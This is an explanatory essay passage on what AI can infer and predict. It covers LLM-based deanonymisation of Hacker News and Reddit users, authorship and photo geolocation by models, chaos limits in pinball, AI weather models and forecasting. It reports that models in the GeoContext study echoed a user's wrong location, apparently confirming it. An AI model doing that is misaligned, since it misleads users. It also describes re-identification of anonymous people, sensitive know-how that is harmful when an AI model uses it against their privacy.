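Lermen and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a program uses everything an account has posted to find the same person in a list. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to an account on the technology forum Hacker News, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The program had to find the right account among about 89,000.

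A program like this can decline to answer, so it is measured by both recall, the share of people for whom it finds the right match, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. At 99% precision, its recall was 45%, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. When Lermen and colleagues varied the size of the list, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, although identifying one person in the larger list takes about 6.5 more bits.

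The program matched a much smaller share of people when they had revealed less. The group split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a large film forum and several smaller ones, and kept only what the users had said about particular films. At 90% precision, the program matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

In another test, with no list to choose from, an AI agent with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, was wrong about 25 and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Among 33 scientists from a set of published interviews, it named nine correctly and two wrongly, as far as the researchers could judge by hand. Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News users are easier to find than most, since people who publicly link their accounts care less about staying anonymous.

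Precision also depends on how many of the people are on the list. Suppose a program finds 45% of those who are on it and wrongly names a candidate for 1% of those who are not. If everyone is on the list, that error never occurs. If only one person in a hundred is, then in 10,000 searches the program finds 45 people and wrongly names a candidate for 99 others, so more than two thirds of its answers are false. The researchers' program can reduce such errors by answering only when its confidence is very high. By their estimate, it could keep its precision at 90% even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of those who did.

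### Why the apple is a different problem

A place or an author comes from a finite list that the model already knows. In training, the model has also seen many clues paired with their answers, such as captioned photographs and signed essays. It has in effect learned how likely each clue is under each answer, and Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each answer given the clue. The apple film comes with no list of possible laws, and there are no films from worlds with other laws to learn from. Even a complete list would not let the model choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's, because three frames would look the same under both.

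The photographs would pose a problem like the apple if they showed a beach on an unknown planet. A model might infer a good deal about the sand, the waves and the height of the sun, but it could not identify the beach because it would have no other beaches on that planet to compare it with.

Still, the cases support Yudkowsky's point about faint correlations. Few people would have expected the colour of the sky over a plain, or the phrasing of a peer review, to carry as much information as it does. Their intuition was wrong by many bits, so a claim that some other fact cannot be in the data needs a calculation to support it.

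### When the answer is not on the list

A model can recognise an author only if it has read their work. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. Piper also tested it, with permission, on texts by friends who publish little. Claude failed to name them but often named other people in the same circle, and in one case it guessed two members of the chat group where the text had appeared. The group's style apparently carried enough information for Claude to identify the group, and it then chose members it had heard of. A reasoner that follows Bayes' theorem makes this kind of error when its prior for the true author is almost zero.

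Models make a similar mistake with photographs that lack clues. In *GeoContext* (2026), models received each picture along with a location from the user that was between 0.5 and 6 km from the true one. For 44 sites with readable clues, their answers moved away from the user's location and towards the true one. For 65 sites without such clues, the typical answer was as far from the truth as the user's location was, at least when the user was off by less than 3 km. The models were repeating the location they had received, so a user who suspected the wrong place would have seen it apparently confirmed.

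It may be impossible for any reasoner to tell where the photographs of the lawn and the river water were taken, because similar grass and silt occur in many countries. A failure by o3 does not prove this, since a botanist might see more in the grass. The error about the house in Michigan is more worrying, because the house offered more clues than the plain did and o3 put the chance that it was within 15 km of its guess in Minnesota at about 40%. When Alexander looked up the Minnesota street, he found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood.

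The best models' confidence is a better guide to whether they have named the right author. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it had the right author 87% of the time. It was wrong with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was the least accurate model and the most confident on average. At a rate of 0.3%, Fable 5.2 would still give about 3,000 wrong names with at least 80% confidence in a million texts.

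## Predicting pinball and the weather

An intelligence can try to infer facts about the past, such as where a photograph was taken or who wrote a text, or facts about the future. If the laws governing a system are deterministic, its present state determines its future, but a forecaster has to measure that state precisely enough to work the future out. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so forecasting further ahead requires a more precise measurement.

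### Three disks and a ball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an essay written for the research group AI Impacts, uses a simplified pinball table to argue that chaos limits even a superintelligence. The table is level and has no friction. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball bounces among the disks like light between curved mirrors, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible.

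Imagine two launches along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. On a disk of radius R, the balls hit points where the surface faces slightly different directions, at least d/R apart. Reflection doubles that difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

(2L / R) × d = 5d

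and after N bounces it is at least 5^N × d.

Each bounce therefore removes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of the player's initial information. If the player knows the ball's position to a micrometre and needs to predict it to a centimetre, the error can grow by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which takes 5.7 bounces. Measuring a million times more finely adds 20 bits, or 8.6 bounces, but would require locating the ball to a hundredth of the width of an atom.

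Heninger puts the limit on how precisely the ball's position can be known at one atom's width, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Each bounce multiplies that uncertainty by 5, so after 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so one of two balls that started an atom's width apart could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. He concludes that nobody can predict the game for more than 12 bounces, however intelligent they are.

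### How firm is the figure of twelve?

Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as the reason for stopping at an atom's width. Under this principle, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precise its velocity can be. But the effect shrinks as the object gets heavier. A standard pinball weighs about 80 grams, and fixing its position to an atom's width makes its velocity uncertain by only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. For a ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between precision in position and in velocity leaves an error of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres at the first disk. That is about 12 million times smaller than an atom, and it raises Heninger's limit from 12 bounces to about 22.

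An atom's width is still a sensible practical figure, because the disks are made of atoms and their surfaces are bumpy and vibrate on that scale. Heninger also says that manufacturing errors in a real machine are much larger.

Two of his simplifications affect the growth rate, in opposite directions. He leaves out the distance and angle already between the paths before each bounce. He also treats the ball as a point, although a real one is about 2.7 cm wide. Its centre turns back 1.35 cm before the edge of a disk, so the centre moves like a point among disks with a radius of 3.35 cm and gaps of 2.3 cm. The table shows the effect of each change. The last two rows are for a ball going straight back and forth between two disks, where errors grow most slowly.

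| Calculation | Growth per bounce | Bits per bounce | Bounces, starting from an atom's width | Bounces, starting from the quantum limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger's | 5 | 2.3 | 12 | 22 |
| With the omitted terms | 6.9 | 2.8 | 10 | 19 |
| With those terms and a ball of real size | 3.0 | 1.6 | 17 | 32 |

Heninger is right that the limit is low, though it is not exactly 12 bounces. In every row, halving the starting error adds less than one bounce to the prediction, and the calculation does not depend on how well the player thinks.

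### Why the weather may have a fixed horizon

In pinball, better measurements always let us predict a few more bounces, but weather forecasts may have a fixed limit. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that even a nearly perfect measurement of today's weather would not help us forecast the weather beyond a certain date.

His argument depends on the range of sizes in the atmosphere, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide. Small swirls change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to the larger swirls around them. In the kind of turbulence seen at scales below about 400 km, halving the size of a swirl shortens its timescale by a factor of about 0.63. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from motions 200 km across to motions 400 km across. It then takes 0.63 days to get from 100 km to 200 km, 0.40 days from 50 km to 100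 km, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days

however small the first error was. Instruments that recorded every gust on Earth would gain at most 1.7 days over instruments that recorded only motions of 200 km or more. In Lorenz's simplified model, errors reached even the largest weather systems in about two weeks.

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. They also cite critics who say that Lorenz's model leaves out processes that affect the real limit, as Lorenz later acknowledged. Newer simulations give somewhat longer horizons, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

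Selz and Craig ran ICON, a German weather model that calculates the weather from the laws of physics, from several starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement error (*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, 2026). A thousandfold improvement in precision is worth about 10 bits. In the most detailed run, the variance of the wind between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, so the wind error grew about 300-fold and used up 8 of the 10 bits. The 10 bits would have lasted about 10 days if errors this small doubled about once a day, as errors of today's size do.

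In the runs at coarser resolution, the limit was 12 to 13 days, by a threshold that Selz and Craig chose. They also found that the rapid error growth takes over only once the starting error falls to about a tenth of today's. Until then, each extra bit of measurement precision extends the forecast range by roughly a day, the ordinary rate.

### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit with GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned how the atmosphere changes over six hours by training on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. It contains no equations of physics.

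Researchers started with ERA5's record for a date in 2020, had GraphCast forecast the following days, and compared the forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state should change to reduce the error, adjusted the numbers slightly, and repeated the process many times, gradually extending the forecast to 14 days. Across 732 starting times, the error on day 10 fell by 86% on average and by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, by a common standard, and kept some skill until day 33.

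Vonich and Hakim present this as proof that such starting states exist. They do not claim to know how to find one in advance, because they adjusted each starting state using the weather of the following weeks. The forecasts fitted to 14 days lost their advantage at around day 30, about 16 days after their last data. Those fitted to 32 days lost it at about day 37. Neither set predicted much further beyond its data than an ordinary good forecast does.

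To explain this result, Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. They argue that if these errors overwhelmed the large systems within two weeks, no starting state without the small scales should stay close to the real weather for a month.

Some of the gain may instead have come from adjustments that compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. The method could adjust 82 quantities at each of 65,160 grid points and at two moments, which is more than 10 million numbers. To test this, Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. Pangu-Weather's error on day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gain was therefore specific to GraphCast, though Pangu-Weather was also at a disadvantage because it could use only some of the adjusted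 numbers. The adjustments may also have corrected real errors in ERA5. They were about as large as typical errors in weather records, and on average they strengthened air circulation in the tropics, which independent measurements suggest ERA5 makes too weak.

Even if Vonich and Hakim are right about the atmosphere, the practical gain may be small. They found that the difference between two nearly identical GraphCast forecasts doubles every day from about day 3. By day 27 it has doubled 24 times, growing by a factor of about 17 million, so a forecaster would need an extremely precise starting state. Precision also limited their own computations, and they had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers to fit more than 14 days.

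*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, while some slowly changing patterns remain predictable for longer. It notes that nobody has repeated the experiment with a model other than GraphCast.

### AI models that miss the butterfly effect

GraphCast's evidence about the limit is only as reliable as its modeling of error growth, which there are reasons to doubt. Selz and Craig gave six AI models the same tiny differences in starting state as ICON. None of the AI models reproduced the butterfly effect, their name for the rapid spread of tiny errors from small scales to large. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a large model from Microsoft, errors of every size grew slowly, which would mean that good enough measurements could make forecasts possible arbitrarily far ahead.

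Other models, including GraphCast, did show fast early error growth, but it came from rounding errors in the graphics chips. The fast growth disappeared in two of the models when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor. In real weather, and in ICON, new errors appear mainly in areas of heavy rain, whereas in these models they were spread evenly over the globe.

Newer models that generate many possible forecasts do not clearly solve the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* and concluded that they struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of errors. At a scale of 400 km, however, three of the four started with errors already as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM's errors had room to grow, and they did not grow as fast as they should have.

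Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think the cause is the training data, which records the weather on a coarse grid and at long intervals. Part of their evidence comes from a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When the same kind of network was trained on the full data, small errors grew rapidly, as they should, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

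The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that forecast in steps ranging from one hour to 24. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect. The one-hour version shows something similar to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. It also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, so accumulated errors may explain part of the loss.

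On this account, AI models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small swirls on large weather systems without tracking the swirls themselves. This helps explain one of the clearest failures of scepticism about sparse data. One estimate held that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but current models do it with about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how weather changes, and they can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate applied only to the matching method, though people took it as a limit on what could be learned from the data.

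Researchers still disagree about what the AI models show about the atmosphere. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that those models have known faults too, so an AI model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Nobody can test this directly by running the real atmosphere twice with one tiny difference. But if someone could produce a starting state like Vonich and Hakim's in real time, without using later weather, and forecasts from it stayed useful for four weeks, that would settle much of the argument.

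### Forecasting human affairs

We know of no equations that govern elections or wars, so nobody can calculate how far ahead they can be predicted, as Heninger did for pinball. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) holds that humans show both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale from molecules to societies, and that some of their behaviour can be predicted long in advance.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast geopolitical events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them. They think skilled people already forecast these events about as well as anyone can, and that the remaining error is irreducible.

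The usual score for forecasts shows what that means. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the Brier score is (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it does not, so lower is better. If the best probability that anyone could give with the available evidence is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an event has probability q and a forecaster gives it probability p, the forecaster's expected Brier score, a measure of error, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Skill can reduce the first term to zero but can't change the second. When q is 70%, every forecaster's expected score is at least 0.21.

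Nobody observes q, so we can't tell from a forecaster's score how much of the error was avoidable. On ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) scored about 0.08 in October 2025. The best language model scored about 0.10, which is worse. A perfect forecaster would score 0.08 if every question had a q of about 9% or 91%, but an imperfect forecaster could get the same score on questions that better use of the evidence could have settled. The comparison is a year old, and the institute projected at the time that models would catch up with people around the end of 2026. Catching up would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but going on to beat the best teams of people by a wide margin would. If models levelled off near the human score, that would support them.

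What counts as irreducible also depends on what the forecaster can see. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance to the person calling it but predictable for a robot that watches the coin through a high-speed camera. The second term in the formula is fixed only for a given body of evidence. An AI that read every local newspaper in a country before an election would have more evidence than a human forecaster, so its limit would be lower, though it might still use that evidence badly.

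### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger argues that chaos in pinball limits skill as well as prediction, because someone who cannot predict a system cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Yet in the same essay he describes how professionals succeed by catching the ball with the flippers, aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and avoiding the part of the table where the motion is chaotic. A commenter on LessWrong quotes the claim that the best players can go for days without losing a ball.

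If a player could measure the ball to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course, then by Heninger's figure the error would never exceed half a millimetre, however long the game lasted. Control theorists have proved more generally that a controller can keep an unstable system on course only if it receives information at least as fast as the growing error destroys it, which here means 2.3 bits per bounce. A forecaster who measures only once needs that measurement to supply the 2.3 bits for every bounce in the forecast.

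Chaos can even help a controller. Moving the ball sideways by 0.64 micrometres shifts it by a centimetre six bounces later. But the controller has to know the ball's path with an error smaller than the push, or it can't predict the push's effect.

The commenter who makes the fullest case against Heninger adds that speed, accuracy and force can substitute for one another. Experimental fusion reactors, for example, use fast but not especially clever magnetic controls to hold hot plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A player who needed a high score might also cheat, perhaps by steering the ball with a magnet or reprogramming the machine. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's companion essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argues that intelligence is mainly about steering events toward a goal, and less about predicting them. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar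 to Superintelligence* points out that Heninger's argument would apply equally to people, who routinely plan successfully in a chaotic world.

These replies work best where an agent can observe and act quickly, which is hard to do with the weather. To choose a small push that would prevent a hurricane a month from now, someone would have to forecast what the weather would do without it, and chaos rules out that forecast. Repeated corrections would require instruments and machinery over much of an ocean. The commenter suggests limiting the damage instead, for instance by changing taxes and insurance decades ahead so that fewer people build on exposed coasts. That plan requires a good estimate of how often storms arrive, but not a forecast of any particular storm.

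Such averages are often predictable when individual events are not. AI Impacts notes that a forecaster of chaotic motion may know its statistics but not its path. A thousand coin tosses will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads, even though each toss is unpredictable. Likewise, nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a given day next July, but the average July temperature there over the next ten years is fairly easy to estimate.

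Predictions of averages can still be wrong if the underlying conditions change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that simplified learned models with missing variables fail to predict how a system responds to an outside influence, a warning for AI models of climate change. They also cite studies in which AI weather models did badly on extremes unprecedented in their training data. Sometimes a single event also matters more than the average, such as the path of a hurricane or the result of a close election.

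Skill also can't always make up for having too little to work with. A commenter who sided with Heninger gave the example of the board game Go, in which a superhuman player still loses to an average one who starts with enough extra stones. Another commenter replied that an AI competing with people does not have to overcome the physical limits on prediction. A pinball player who never got tired would win nearly every tournament, even if they could predict no more than 12 bounces ahead, like everyone else.
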